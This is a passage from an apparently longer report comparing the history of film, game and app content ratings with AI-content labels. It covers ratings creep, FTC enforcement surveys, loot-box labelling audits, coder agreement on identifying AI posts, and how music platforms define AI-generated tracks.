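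### Ratings creep in films

Ratings creep is the loosening of a rating over time, so that it admits stronger content than before. In the best-known test of it, *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films* (2004), the Harvard public health researchers Thompson and Yokota compared the American ratings of films released from 1992 to 2003 with the films' content. They covered 1,906 films, according to Esensten's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper.

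They took their measures of content from two websites that describe films for parents. Kids-in-Mind, a commercial site, scores each film from 0 to 10 for sex and nudity, for violence and gore, and for profanity. Screen It! reports on 15 categories of content. Neither site is involved in the official ratings, so the researchers could check whether a PG-13 film from 2003 scored higher than one from 1992.

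Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004) reports that, on average, violence rose in PG and PG-13 films, sexual content in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity in PG-13 and R films. Thompson and Yokota concluded that the ratings board had become more lenient, and that some of the newer PG-13 films might have received an R in 1992.

The averages don't quite establish that conclusion. Suppose PG-13 admits films that score between 3 and 6 for violence. If studios start to make more films that score 6 and fewer that score 3, the average rises even though the board hasn't moved the limit. Studios had some reason to do this, since Thompson and Yokota also found that PG-13 and R films with a warning for violence earned significantly more than those without one. The people who score films for the websites may also have become stricter over the years. The two sites' scores agreed well,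 so a quirk at one site is unlikely, but both could have changed in the same way.

The newspapers' favorite example shows how much the result depends on the scorer. *The Santa Clause* (1994) was rated PG and its 2002 sequel G, yet the study scored the sequel higher for violence and sex. National Catholic Register's *'Ratings Creep'* objected that the original has jokes about sleeping "buck naked" and a phone number called 1-800-Spank-Me, while the sequel's rudest language is a childish bathroom word. The original is also about divorced parents, which may upset a small child more than anything in the sequel. A panel of parents can consider that effect, which a violence score doesn't measure.

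*The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* (Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer, 2010) provides better evidence that the limit itself moved. It scored 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006 for how explicit their violence and sex were. Violence in R films became more explicit, and films that would once have received an R increasingly received a PG-13. The study found no such shift into PG-13 for sex, and only R films had become more sexually explicit than films made before the ratings began.

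For *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (2013), Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues had coders divide top-selling films into five-minute segments and record whether each segment contained violence and, from 1985 on, whether the violence involved guns. Gun violence in PG-13 films more than tripled between 1985, the first full year of that rating, and 2012. By 2012, PG-13 films contained at least as much gun violence as R films. Romer and two colleagues reported in 2017 that the rise had continued through 2015.

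Researchers who used different measures and different sets of films all found that PG-13 came to admit more violence. They disagree about whether it came to admit more sex, perhaps because Thompson and Yokota included small releases and the other teams studied only the biggest hits. Parents who cared mainly about nudity could probably rely on a PG-13 about as well in 2006 as in 1986, but parents who cared about shootings could not.

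### Content without a descriptor

Content descriptors are easier to check than age grades, because a researcher can look for the content and see whether the box mentions it. Haninger and Thompson did this in *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games* (2004) for games the ESRB rated T, or suitable from age 13. They drew a random sample of 81 games from the 396 T-rated titles on the major American consoles, played each for at least an hour, and compared what they saw with the descriptors on the box.

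| Content | Games in which the players found it | Games in which a descriptor matched |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 79 | 77 |
| Blood | 34 | 22 |
| Sexual themes | 22 | 16 |
| Profanity | 22 | 14 |
| Alcohol, tobacco or other drugs | 12 | 1 |

The ESRB almost always labeled violence but rarely labeled drugs or alcohol. Of the 81 games, 39 (48%) had content that could have justified a descriptor they lacked. Seven games had a descriptor for content the players never saw, though some of it may have appeared after the first hour. Because the players saw only that first hour, the true number of games with missing descriptors is probably higher than 39.

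The results were worse for games rated M, for players 17 and over. Thompson, Tepichin and Haninger played 36 of them for *Content and Ratings of Mature-Rated Video Games* (2006) and found that 29 (81%) had content that could have justified a descriptor the game lacked.

The ESRB has a reasonable defense. It assigns descriptors relative to the age grade and doesn't intend them as a complete list, so a little swearing may get no mention in a game already rated M. Buyers who take the descriptors as a complete list will think that anything unmentioned is absent, and people may make the same mistake about photographs with no AI label.

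A board can also leave something out because it wasn't looking for it. Smoking appeared in 79% of the films in the Harvard study, but the film board never gave it as a reason for a rating because smoking wasn't among its criteria. The board mentioned alcohol or drugs for 18% of films, while Screen It! found tobacco, alcohol or drugs in 95%. The board said in 2007 that it would begin to consider smoking, but parents still can't learn much about it from a PG-13 rating. According to *Tobacco Use in Top-Grossing Movies*, which covers 2010 to 2018, tobacco appeared in 25% of Disney's PG-13 films and 56% of Sony's.

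If a warning for every on-screen cigarette had appeared on four films in five, parents would soon have stopped reading it.

There is less evidence on whether two boards would treat the same work alike. The best figure comes from *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, which calculated how much time each teenager had spent on violent games, first using the European PEGI descriptors and then the ESRB's. The two totals had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is high, but because it compares hours of play, a few very popular games on which the boards agree could account for most of it. It also concerns whether a game is violent at all, which is an easier question than which age it suits.

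### Whether standards should move with public taste

Jack Valenti, who designed the American film ratings in 1968 and still ran the studios' trade association in 2004, thought the Harvard study was "deeply flawed". He told Esensten that it assumed Americans had the same "acceptability bar" as fifteen years earlier. His example was *Midnight Cowboy*, which had an X rating when it won the Academy Award for best picture. The board changed the rating to an R in 1971 without asking for any cuts. Valenti has a point, because a board that still rated films by the standards of 1969 would be of little use to parents now.

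But if the board simply follows taste, parents at the time should mostly agree with its grades, and the grades should loosen most on subjects parents no longer mind. The evidence for both predictions is mixed.

Walsh and Gentile (2001), in *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings*, asked parents to rate films, programs and games and compared their ratings with the industry's. When an industry had rated something unsuitable for children, the parents agreed. They disagreed with many of the lower ratings, especially those that declared a work suitable for teenagers. Their main objection was to violence, which PG-13 had come to allow more of. The parents used a scoring tool from the National Institute on Media and the Family, a campaigning group that Walsh had founded, and they may have been stricter than most.

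An older Gallup poll points the same way. Carlson's *Poll Measures Potentially Offensive Movie Content* reported that Americans were most offended by racial stereotypes and graphic violence in films, and least by nudity and sex. That suggests the board had its priorities backward, but the poll covered the general public, and an adult who doesn't mind nudity may still not want a ten-year-old to see it.

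Later evidence is more favorable to Valenti. The Geena Davis Institute's *Movie Ratings* (2015) reported that sex and nudity were parents' top concern, while violence and most bad language had fallen toward the bottom of the list. Parents also seem to accept children over 14 seeing some gun use on screen, as long as the shooter has a good reason and the film leaves out the upsetting results, according to research cited in *The association between the rise of gun violence in popular US primetime television dramas and gun homicides*. The violence in many PG-13 films fits this description.

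These findings could mean that the board follows parents, or that parents have grown used to what the board lets through, and a poll can't show which. PG-13 films were already becoming more violent in the 1990s, and the parents Walsh and Gentile surveyed still objected to violence in 2001. This timing suggests that the board relaxed its standards first and parents accepted the change later, although the surveys asked different people different questions.

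Valenti also argued that parents' opinion of the ratings mattered more than the Harvard study. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in the ratings leave parents in the lurch* cites the industry's 2003 survey, in which 76% of parents with children under 13 gave a favorable answer about the system. But parents who don't know that the ratings have drifted can still be content with them.

Thompson's most persuasive complaint, which she made to Esensten, is that parents who judge PG-13 by the films of a decade ago "are in for some surprises". Even a justified change in standards leaves people who learned the old ones misinformed. The British board at least publishes its new limits when it revises its guidelines, whereas the American board moved the limit on violence without announcing it.

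Standards seem to hold better where a board's rule is based on something anyone can count. *Beetlejuice* got a PG in 1988 although a character uses the harshest sexual swear word, but one use now normally means at least a PG-13. Thompson and Yokota's results are consistent with this. They found that profanity rose in PG-13 and R films but reported no such rise for PG.

Countable rules can also be applied inconsistently, and filmmakers write up to the limit. In Decent Films' *Ratings Creep?*, the critic Nell Minow complains that the board has applied the one-word rule unevenly. The article adds that a limit of one invites filmmakers to use the word exactly once, as when Jim Carrey screams it into the camera in *Bruce Almighty*.

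### How far trained coders agree about AI

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), from Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen, contains the first careful measurement of agreement about AI content. The researchers wanted to know the share of AI content that platforms label, so they first had to decide which posts were AI content. Three of them, all with long experience of such material, sorted 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube into "fully generated or manipulated", "partially generated or manipulated", "no signs" and "unclear". They then decided whether each post was a deepfake under the European Commission's guidelines.

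To judge how well coders agree, researchers have to subtract the agreement that would come about by luck. Suppose two coders look at 100 posts and each marks 28 of them as AI. If they had handed out their marks at random, they would both have said "AI" for about 8 posts and both have said "not AI" for about 52, so they would have agreed on 60 posts without looking at any. Now suppose they in fact agree on 85. That is 25 better than luck, out of a possible 40:

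(0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.63

This figure, Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". Klaus Krippendorff, whose related measure the auditors also used, was stricter. He wanted 0.80 for firm conclusions and would accept 0.667 for tentative ones.

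Rijsbosch and colleagues reached 0.59 to 0.69 on their main labels. Some of their results for individual questions, from the 453 posts that two people coded, show why the correction matters:

| What the two coders had to decide | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Fully generated, partially generated, no signs or unclear | 83.0% | 0.68 |
| Whether the post is a deepfake | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| Which technique probably made it | 85.1% | 0.59 |
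| Whether it realistically resembles its subject | 78.4% | 0.55 |
| Whether it shows a person, object, place or event | 91.0% | 0.49 |
| Whether it contains an AI icon or sticker | 99.6% | 0.00 |

The last row is correct, although it looks wrong. The coders disagreed about the icon on only about two posts, but icons were so rare that two people who never looked for one would have agreed just as often.

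On the main question, two experts using the same codebook disagreed on about one post in six. That level of agreement is decent, but not very good for a public label. All three experts coded the first 50 posts and agreed on the main label 74% of the time. They agreed more often on the rest after discussing their differences. They settled every remaining disagreement by discussion, sometimes after searching the internet or inspecting the account that posted the content. Film boards work in roughly this way, but no platform could do this for every upload.

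Coders disagreed partly because they had only the finished post and couldn't always tell whether AI was involved. They could find no flaw in a few posts that carried a platform's AI label. A record company labeling its own song doesn't have this problem, because it knows who sang. Other disagreements were about the definitions and would remain even if everybody knew how the work was made. The auditors found the line especially subjective for partly generated content and for videos with several segments.

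The audit's coders agreed as well on whether a post misleads as on how much AI it contains, with a kappa of 0.68 for each. A deepfake label isn't quite a harm label, since a post can look falsely authentic without doing any damage, and the coders applied the deepfake test only to posts they had already marked as generated, manipulated or unclear. Still, these figures don't support the objection to harm labels that graders would find it easier to agree on the amount of AI.

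### One song under three definitions

Thompson wanted one rating system for all media, partly because the same title could be a PG-13 film and an M-rated game, as *The Chronicles of Riddick* was. Valenti answered that nobody could rate 2,200 hours of television a day. The *Riddick* film and game were different works, but the same music recording can now get different AI labels.

Under IFPI's definitions, a song written by a person and played by a human band is "AI-Generated" if software sings the lead vocal in a clone of a real singer's voice.

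Apple Music uses a lower bar and a single level. In March 2026 it introduced four tags for record companies and distributors to attach to their music, covering artwork, track, composition and music video (Music Business Worldwide, *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*). A company should use the track tag when AI generated "a material portion" of the recording. In August, Apple told its partners that the tags would become compulsory and that listeners would see them later in the year as a "Made With AI" label (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). A lead vocal would almost certainly count as material, so the song would get the label.

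Apple's email also covers anything "primarily derived from a generative AI service", a phrase that is "very much open to interpretation" (Complete Music Update, 2026). This ambiguity probably matters less than that of "material portion", because a track that comes mainly from an AI service will nearly always contain a material portion made by AI. The harder cases involve smaller uses of AI, such as AI strings behind a human singer. Apple leaves these to the companies that deliver the music, saying they are "best positioned to know". According to PPC Land's *Apple Music's new AI tags put the honesty burden on labels*, the technical documentation still described the tags as optional when they came out, and Alston found the same wording in August, two days after Apple's email.

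Since October 2026, YouTube Music has labeled songs that generative AI "primarily" created. *Hate AI songs?* (McNeal, 2026) gives the example of an artist who used AI for both the composition and the vocals. The song with the cloned singer has AI vocals but a human composition, so it is unclear whether AI "primarily" created it.

The cases around this one come out no more evenly:

| Recording | Record industry | Apple Music | YouTube Music |
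|---|---|---|---|
| Made entirely from a prompt | AI-Generated | Made With AI | Labeled |
| Human song and band, AI-cloned lead vocal | AI-Generated | Made With AI | Unclear |
| Same, but a human sang and AI changed the voice | Unclear | Probably Made With AI | Unclear |
| Human singer and band, AI strings in the background | AI-Assisted | Depends on "material" | Probably no label |
| Human singer and band, song written by AI | No label | Made With AI | Unclear |

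The third row shows a common way to clone a voice. A person sings the whole song, and software replaces the sound of the voice while keeping the timing and phrasing. A record company could defend either label, because a human performed the lead vocal, as IFPI's lower grade requires, but the listener hears a synthetic voice.

The last row shows that Apple has a tag for lyrics and composition, while the record industry's scheme, from IFPI, doesn't cover them. The same track could therefore have no AI label in one place and "Made With AI" in another, and both would be correct by their own definitions. Listeners who compare the two will probably conclude that somebody is hiding something.

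In Australia, the grade now affects whether a recording can chart. ARIA (2026), the Australian record industry's association, has excluded wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts since the end of August and uses the July definitions to separate generated from assisted recordings. The immediate cause was the "Like a Prayer" cover that musicians had been unable to classify. PBS News' *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* describes it as the work of an Australian producer who used AI for the vocals and drums. It reached number two and spent 16 weeks in the top 20.

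That cover is "AI-Generated" under the July definitions, although Madonna and her co-writer wrote the song long before such software existed. ARIA also requires that "humans wrote the song", a condition it seems to have added itself. Under that condition, a band performing a song written by AI would be kept out of the charts even though the record industry wouldn't give the recording an AI label.

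### Whether "AI-Assisted" will stretch

The label "AI-Assisted" could lose its meaning in two ways. Companies could apply it to recordings that contain more and more AI, as PG-13 came to include films that would once have been rated R. Or AI could become so common in recording software that almost every song qualifies, which would make the label about as uninformative as a smoking warning on four films in five.

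The lead vocal rule will be hard to stretch in the first way, because it is about as definite as the film board's rule on swearing, and it will probably hold about as well. People will also tailor their work to fit it. A producer who has generated a whole track from a prompt could hire a singer and a few session musicians to copy it note by note, and the result might need no label at all, because composition doesn't count. YouTube's rules for video create a similar incentive. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* notes that the prominent label covers photorealistic AI music videos but not animated ones, which gives artists a reason to prefer animation.

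The terms "key" and "primary" instruments leave more room for interpretation. A company that wants a track in the charts will be inclined to decide that the AI drums were not primary, which is easier to defend for a folk song than for a dance track. Appeals may eventually settle what the terms mean, as they do for film boards. DW reports that artists can challenge an exclusion from the Australian charts and provide evidence of how they made a recording.

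The second kind of stretching is already visible in pictures. In 2024, extending a photo's background was enough to trigger Meta's "Made with AI" label. About two years later, under the codebook that Rijsbosch and colleagues took from the Commission's guidelines, the same kind of edit, "edge image completion", is standard editing, along with color correction, noise reduction and red-eye removal. Posts with only such edits don't count as AI content.

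The guidelines sensibly treat an edit as standard unless it changes the meaning or substance of the content, so removing a dust spot is standard but inserting a person isn't. This test doesn't depend on which tool made the edit, so it should still work once every photo editor includes AI. But it doesn't grade the edits that do change meaning or substance. The auditors classed a video as "partially generated" if it had any AI segment, however short, so the class runs from a video with a two-second AI insert to a film that is nearly all synthetic.

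Music has no equivalent list, and IFPI hasn't published examples of the "expressive elements" that make a recording "AI-Assisted". In 2023 the surviving Beatles released "Now and Then" after software had separated John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old cassette. The software didn't generate any of his singing, so the label presumably wouldn't apply. But a newer restoration tool that rebuilds a few damaged syllables does generate some of the singing. Software that tunes a vocal or adds a harmony raises the same question of whether the label applies, in thousands of ordinary recordings. If record companies apply the label strictly, it will spread to most pop music, and if they apply it loosely, it will come to mean only the AI use that a company feels it has to disclose.

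IFPI describes its scheme as "designed to evolve as technology and requirements change". It is right to admit that the definitions may change, but an "AI-Assisted" label may stand for a different amount of AI in 2030 than in 2026. Listeners will need to know when the definition changed, and a date or version number in the track's metadata would be an easy way to record it.

If companies gradually put the milder label on recordings with more AI in them, outsiders could not prove it from the songs alone, although researchers were able to prove a similar shift in the PG-13 rating from the films. Outsiders would need the session files, and at present only artists who have been removed from a chart have a reason to hand those over.

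## How far ratings are applied and enforced

Even after a board has settled its criteria, a rating can fail in two ways. A seller may ignore a correct rating, as when a shop sells an M-rated game to a thirteen-year-old. A work may also have the wrong rating or none. If an app containing a slot machine is rated 4+, small children can get it even if the store enforces the rating perfectly.

Researchers can test sellers fairly easily by sending in a child and seeing whether the seller makes the sale. Testing the ratings takes longer because someone has to check the content of each product.

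### Teenagers at the till

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, began testing in 2000 whether sellers enforced ratings. A contractor hired 13- to 16-year-olds to visit theaters and stores without a parent and try to buy a ticket to an R-rated film, an M-rated game, or a CD with the Parental Advisory mark. Later surveys added DVDs. FTC (2003) reports visits to 899 theaters and stores in 39 states. No federal law backed these ratings. The FTC relied on the industries to regulate themselves because the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits how far the government can restrict the content of films, games and songs.

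The table shows the percentage of teenagers who managed to buy each product. The last survey ran from April to June 2012, and the FTC published it in March 2013.

| Survey | M-rated games | R-rated film tickets | R-rated DVDs | Explicit-content CDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | not tested | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% | 48% | not tested | 90% |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 81% | 83% |
| 2006 | 42% | 39% | 71% | 76% |
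| 2008 | 20% | 35% | 47% | 56% |
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | 54% | 72% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 33% | 38% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 30% | 47% |

In 2000, stores rarely refused to sell a teenager an M-rated game, but by 2012 they turned away about seven in eight who tried to buy one. Sellers of the other products also improved, but less steadily, and some of the ups and downs are noise. In the 2010–11 survey, teenagers tried to buy only 264 film tickets, so the result could easily be five or six points off by chance. The apparent rise from 28% to 33% in the share of attempts that succeeded therefore means little.

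The surveys make sellers look a little stricter than they are, because the FTC sent its shoppers to national and regional chains, and smaller businesses probably do worse. In the 2010–11 results, AMC's theaters sold tickets to 11% of the teenagers, while theaters outside the eight named chains sold to 49%. The surveys also cover only the sale, so they leave out a boy who buys a ticket for a PG-13 film and walks into the R-rated one next door, or one whose older brother buys the game for him.

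### Why games improved most

The threat of a law was greater for games than for films or music. Several states passed laws against selling violent games to minors, and although courts kept blocking them, the games industry had to defend itself each time. In the best-known case, the Supreme Court struck down a California law in June 2011. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) reported that shops refused 80% of underage buyers, which was strong evidence for the industry because it came from a federal agency. The Court's website still has the report's page on shop enforcement among the sources cited in its opinions.

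The threat may explain why shops started refusing to sell M-rated games to teenagers, but it can't explain why they continued. Teenagers could buy these games 13% of the time both a few months before the Court's decision and a year after it.

The FTC also published each chain's results by name, which probably helped, though evidently not with every company. In 2009 it singled out Toys "R" Us for selling M-rated games to 44% of the teenagers in its survey, and the figure fell to 10% in the next one. The same report criticized Best Buy and Target for selling R-rated DVDs to minors. Best Buy's figure fell from 59% to 32% in the next survey, but Target's fell only from 65% to 61%, and was still 51% in 2012. The first round of publicity, from the 2000 report, achieved little. A year later, sales of games to minors had fallen by seven percentage points, but tickets and CDs were no harder for them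 to buy than before.

Industries also used good enforcement results as publicity. In *Federal Trade Commission Survey On Finds Compliance With Movie Rating System* (2013), the Motion Picture Association told the press that enforcement was at an "all-time high". Two years earlier, CGMagazine's *Study* quoted a delighted response from the games industry, which could say it had the best enforcement record of all.

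Checkout practices are the explanation with the most direct evidence. By 2009, according to the FTC, all eight large game retailers it asked had a policy against selling M-rated games to anyone under 17. Seven had registers that prompted the cashier to ask for photo identification whenever an M-rated game was scanned. Most also belonged to a council run by the ESRB, the American game ratings board, which sent in its own undercover shoppers twice a year. The council's November 2008 audit found that stores turned away 80% of minors, the same figure the FTC reported.

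Enforcement can depend heavily on how a store handles a product. In 2012, Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs to about half of those who tried. Both ratings set the limit at 17, and the company had the same reputation to protect with both products. The FTC (2007) had also noticed that the early improvement in enforcement for games was concentrated in national chains. This would be expected if a change to the registers caused the improvement, since a chain can reprogram all its registers at once.

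A register prompt does not prevent a sale if the cashier ignores it. Kmart's registers also asked for identification for CDs with the Parental Advisory mark, yet in 2009 Kmart sold them to minors as readily as Borders, which had a policy but apparently no prompt. In the next survey, Kmart sold to 29% of the teenagers, the lowest rate of any chain, while Borders sold to 67%. Kmart's staff may have begun to take the prompt seriously, but its figure is based on only 17 visits.

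Music probably came last because the Parental Advisory mark names no age, so at most stores a cashier who sold an explicit recording to a thirteen-year-old broke no rule. Of the seven large music retailers the FTC asked, two refused to sell such recordings to buyers under 17 and one refused buyers under 13. Most AI labels likewise require nothing of sellers, and the only compliance anyone can measure is whether the label is present. The Australian charts are an exception, because a track classed as wholly AI-generated loses its place.

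The FTC's series has no comparison group because the agency tested every product it was worried about. Other changes in those years, such as generally stricter ID checks, could explain part of the improvement.

### Buying without a cashier

While stores got stricter, teenagers gained ways to buy games without going to one. In 2009 the FTC looked at gift cards, which anyone could buy with cash. All six of the game retailers' websites it examined let people use the cards to buy M-rated games. Three asked buyers to confirm that they were old enough, but buyers could lie.

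Studios also got around the ratings by releasing "unrated" DVDs of films that had been rated for theaters, sometimes restoring scenes they had cut to get a milder rating. Among the twelve best-selling violent R-rated films that came out on DVD in both versions in 2007, the unrated version outsold the rated one by about eight to one. In response, the film industry required packaging and print advertisements to give the original rating, but it didn't require studios to have the new version rated.

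Phone games now account for much of game sales, and their age checks are weak. Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain in early 2024. Only 35 asked the player's age, and none verified the answer. *Coin Master* asked players to affirm that they were over 18 and offered a single button, "CONFIRM". *Toy Blast* was rated 4+ in Apple's store but would not run unless the player claimed to be an adult, and players who gave the wrong answer could immediately change it.

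### Who puts on the loot-box label

Loot boxes are packs of random virtual items that players buy without knowing what is inside, and many parents and researchers think they are too much like gambling. In April 2020 the ESRB and its European counterpart, PEGI, announced a label for games that sell them, "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". The label is a good test of whether makers declare what they should, because it takes very little judgement to decide whether a game sells random items for money, and a researcher can check by playing.

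*Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) compared PEGI and the ESRB on 66 games that both had rated and at least one had labeled. The boards agreed on only 26 of these, or 39%. Most of the disagreement arose because PEGI had invited publishers to add the label to older games and the ESRB had not. Among the 31 games that both boards had a fair chance to label, they agreed on 26, or 84%.

Five games lacked a label they should have had, and four others had one they probably didn't need, in one case because the publisher was being cautious. These look like ordinary mistakes, with little sign that publishers were hiding anything.

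The Google Play store gets its labels from the IARC questionnaire, which the game's developer fills out. Xiao drew 100 games at random from a list that earlier studies had found to sell loot boxes. Only 29 had the loot box label. He played the other 71 for up to an hour each, and all of them still sold loot boxes.

This result is much worse than the boards', but it doesn't show that makers lied. IARC told Xiao that it required the label only for games submitted for rating after February 2022, which exempted most popular games. Xiao then found, "with little effort", 11 games released after that date without the label. One was *Diablo Immortal*, whose loot boxes had been in the news because its publisher had decided not to release it in Belgium and the Netherlands. IARC replied that makers had submitted many of the 11 before the cutoff, which no outsider could check.

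A parent who saw no label couldn't tell whether a game had no loot boxes or nobody had asked about them. Xiao proposed that the boards put a notice on older games whose makers didn't reply to an inquiry. PEGI objected that so many harmless games would carry the notice that parents would stop paying attention to it. PEGI's objection is reasonable, and any AI labeling scheme that exempts older content, as Article 50 does, will face the same difficulty.

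When Xiao sent IARC a list of 84 unlabeled games, IARC disagreed about five and agreed to label the other 79. Within a week, 77 of them had the label. The system could therefore label games quickly and correctly once someone told it which ones to label, but it did little beyond that. A version of one game for other regions stayed unlabeled because Xiao hadn't listed it separately. IARC also refused to label *Roblox* and *Minecraft*, where players can make and sell loot boxes. Social media companies are in much the same position with AI content, which their users make.

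### Rules that nobody enforced

The British government decided in 2022 to let the games industry regulate its own loot boxes before considering a law. Ukie, the industry's trade body, published eleven principles and gave companies until 18 July 2024 to follow them. Ukie told mobilegamer.biz that companies which didn't could face "severe fines" and removal from app stores.

Xiao and Lund checked the top 100 iPhone games before and after the deadline. Afterward, 81 of the games sold loot boxes. Of these, 23.5% disclosed this on their store page, 8.6% gave the odds for every loot box the researchers found, and none got a parent's consent before a minor could buy one. The researchers had sent Apple and Ukie their findings from the earlier check in June. Every game on that list that had broken the disclosure rules was still breaking them months later.

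Ukie has questioned the researchers' method and motives. Its objection about parental consent is reasonable, because the researchers didn't count Apple's control that lets a parent approve each purchase. They answer that a parent who approves a purchase of "Green Gems" doesn't learn that the child will spend the gems on loot boxes. This dispute doesn't affect the 23.5% figure, which the researchers got by reading the store pages and counting any disclosure they could find, however obscure.

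Outside testing therefore achieved nothing in this case, although the researchers published their results and named the games. Xiao's earlier audit had worked because IARC was able and willing to change the labels itself. Apple could have removed the games but didn't, and Ukie had no means of enforcing its own rules.

In some countries, companies follow laws more often than platform rules. *What are the odds?*, an earlier audit by Xiao and colleagues, found that 64% of the top iPhone games with loot boxes in Britain disclosed the odds, as Apple's rules require. In China, where the law requires disclosure, the figure was 95.6%. But Belgium declared loot boxes to be illegal gambling in 2018, and four years later 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there still sold them. The Belgian gambling regulator had far too few staff to deal with so many foreign companies.

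*Failing to protect the online consumer* tested several consumer rules for games in the Netherlands and found compliance of around 10%, or almost none, with most of them. One rule had perfect compliance, probably because regulators had actively enforced it and Apple had built it into the store, so that makers no longer had to remember it, much as the register prompt worked for M-rated games.

In 2026 the UK's advertising regulator issued an enforcement notice telling publishers to disclose loot boxes in their store listings. When asked why it was targeting publishers and not Apple and Google, a spokesperson said that publishers are ultimately responsible for their advertisements, according to PocketGamer.biz's *UK's ASA issues enforcement notice on loot box transparency in ads*. That is legally correct, but it means persuading hundreds of companies to do something that Apple and Google could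 do for all of them.

### Ages in app stores

The age on an app's store page is supposed to cover the things besides loot boxes that a parent may want to know about. *Is This App Safe for Children?*, a 2013 study by Chen, Xu and colleagues, compared ratings in the Android and Apple stores. At that time Android developers declared how mature their own apps were, and hardly anyone checked. Google has since switched to the IARC questionnaire, but developers still supply the answers.

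Australia provides a recent test of how accurately games are rated. Since 22 September 2024, games with paid loot boxes must be rated at least M (not recommended for children under 15), and games with simulated gambling must be rated R 18+ (legally restricted to adults), according to Australian Classification's *New mandatory classifications for gambling-like content in video games*.

A year later, the University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025) reported that 20% of the top 100 games in Apple's store and 48% of those on Google Play had the wrong rating. The researchers also compared the ages given for 31 top-grossing games in the two stores, the games' privacy policies and their terms of service. Only one game had the same age in all four places, and 58% had four different ages.

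Some of these games may not have broken the law. Pearls and Irritations' *Loot boxes are still rife in kids’ mobile games*, an article by the researchers, explains that the rule applies only to games released, or updated to add or change loot boxes, after it took effect. Parents who rely on the rating are misinformed whether or not the rule applies. Where it does apply, the maximum fine is about $6,000, and the researchers point out that some of these games earn millions of dollars.

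Defend Young Minds' *The Truth About App Store Ratings Most Parents Don’t Know* describes a report by two advocacy groups that looked more broadly for unsuitable content. They found more than 200 apps in Apple's store that were rated 4+, 9+ or 12+ but had content such as sexual material or contact with strangers. This shows that bad ratings exist, but it is hard to tell how common they are without knowing how many apps the groups checked. The Australian audit is better evidence because it started from a fixed list of games and a written rule.

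### Companies that rate their own work under supervision

Self-declaration can work better when others check the ratings. Dutch broadcasters rate their own programs through Kijkwijzer, and they have an incentive to rate them too low. A program rated 12 can't air before 8 p.m. and one rated 16 can't air before 10 p.m., so a milder rating can attract a bigger audience. But NICAM, which runs the scheme, rechecks a sample of the ratings, and viewers can complain to an independent committee, which can fine the broadcaster. The Dutch media regulator assesses whether NICAM checks ratings properly.

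Netflix rates its own catalog in Britain. Its staff tag each title for violence, language and other content, and software turns the tags into a British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rating. The BBFC checks the results against its own guidelines. By the end of 2020 every title on the British service had a BBFC rating, which the board's examiners could not have managed by watching everything themselves.

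Both schemes involve a small number of well-known companies that expect to keep dealing with the same supervisor. The supervisor can watch the whole program, as can any viewer who wants to complain, and a sample of a few hundred titles covers a fair part of what people watch. An app store has far more developers, many of them small and abroad, and a social media platform has millions of uploaders who can open a new account if they lose the old one.

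The supervisors are also less independent than the FTC was. The BBFC is a paid partner of the companies it rates, and NICAM's own reputation depends on Kijkwijzer's, so favourable reports from either deserve somewhat less weight than the FTC's figures. But they can correct a rating or punish a member, which Ukie could not do.

### What to expect of AI labels

The ratings record suggests that compliance with AI labels should be high where outsiders test it at the point where people get the content, publish the results by company, and can count on somebody to act on them. It should be low where huge numbers of makers declare their own work and nobody checks. Labels that depend on an uploader ticking a box should do worst. Labels that a platform's software attaches automatically should do best, since compliance in both shops and app stores was highest when it relied on a machine rather than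 a person's memory.

Testing alone may not be enough to enforce ratings. The FTC tested music stores eight times in twelve years and named the worst of them, but stores still sold explicit CDs to nearly half the teenagers in the last test.

Checking whether AI-generated content is labelled is also harder than checking whether shops enforce age ratings. The FTC knew that its shopper was fifteen and that the game was rated M, so any sale was a failure. Someone who audits AI labels by collecting posts has to work out which ones are AI-generated, and even the experienced coders in the Maastricht and St. Gallen audit often disagreed about that.

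An auditor can get around this by making a video with AI, uploading it without declaring it, and checking whether the platform adds a label. Like the undercover teenager, the auditor knows the right answer in advance. The test measures how well a platform detects AI content, but not how many uploaders are honest, because the auditor is the only uploader. It also doesn't work for record companies, because they put the music labels on their own recordings before anyone outside the company has heard them.

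## How much AI content is labeled

Social media companies often rely on uploaders to declare their use of AI, through a switch or a form field on the upload screen, as Sekwenz describes in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026). If app stores and loot boxes are any guide, most uploaders won't do so. Overall, uploaders have declared AI use a little more often than that comparison suggests, but content meant to mislead is declared about as rarely as the ratings record would suggest.

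### When only the uploader labels

AI labeling on TikTok in 2025 was almost entirely self-declared. That June, AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates platforms, looked for AI images and videos among the top search results. Its report, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), found that 58% of the AI content on TikTok had no label in a first round of data collection and 41% had none in a second. TikTok itself had added only one of the labels, so uploaders had declared about half of their AI content without being forced to. That is a higher share than game makers declared for loot boxes.

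The count is generous because it includes hashtags and captions that viewers often can't see without opening the description. AI Forensics found only 13 AI posts on Instagram, and three of them (23%) had a label.

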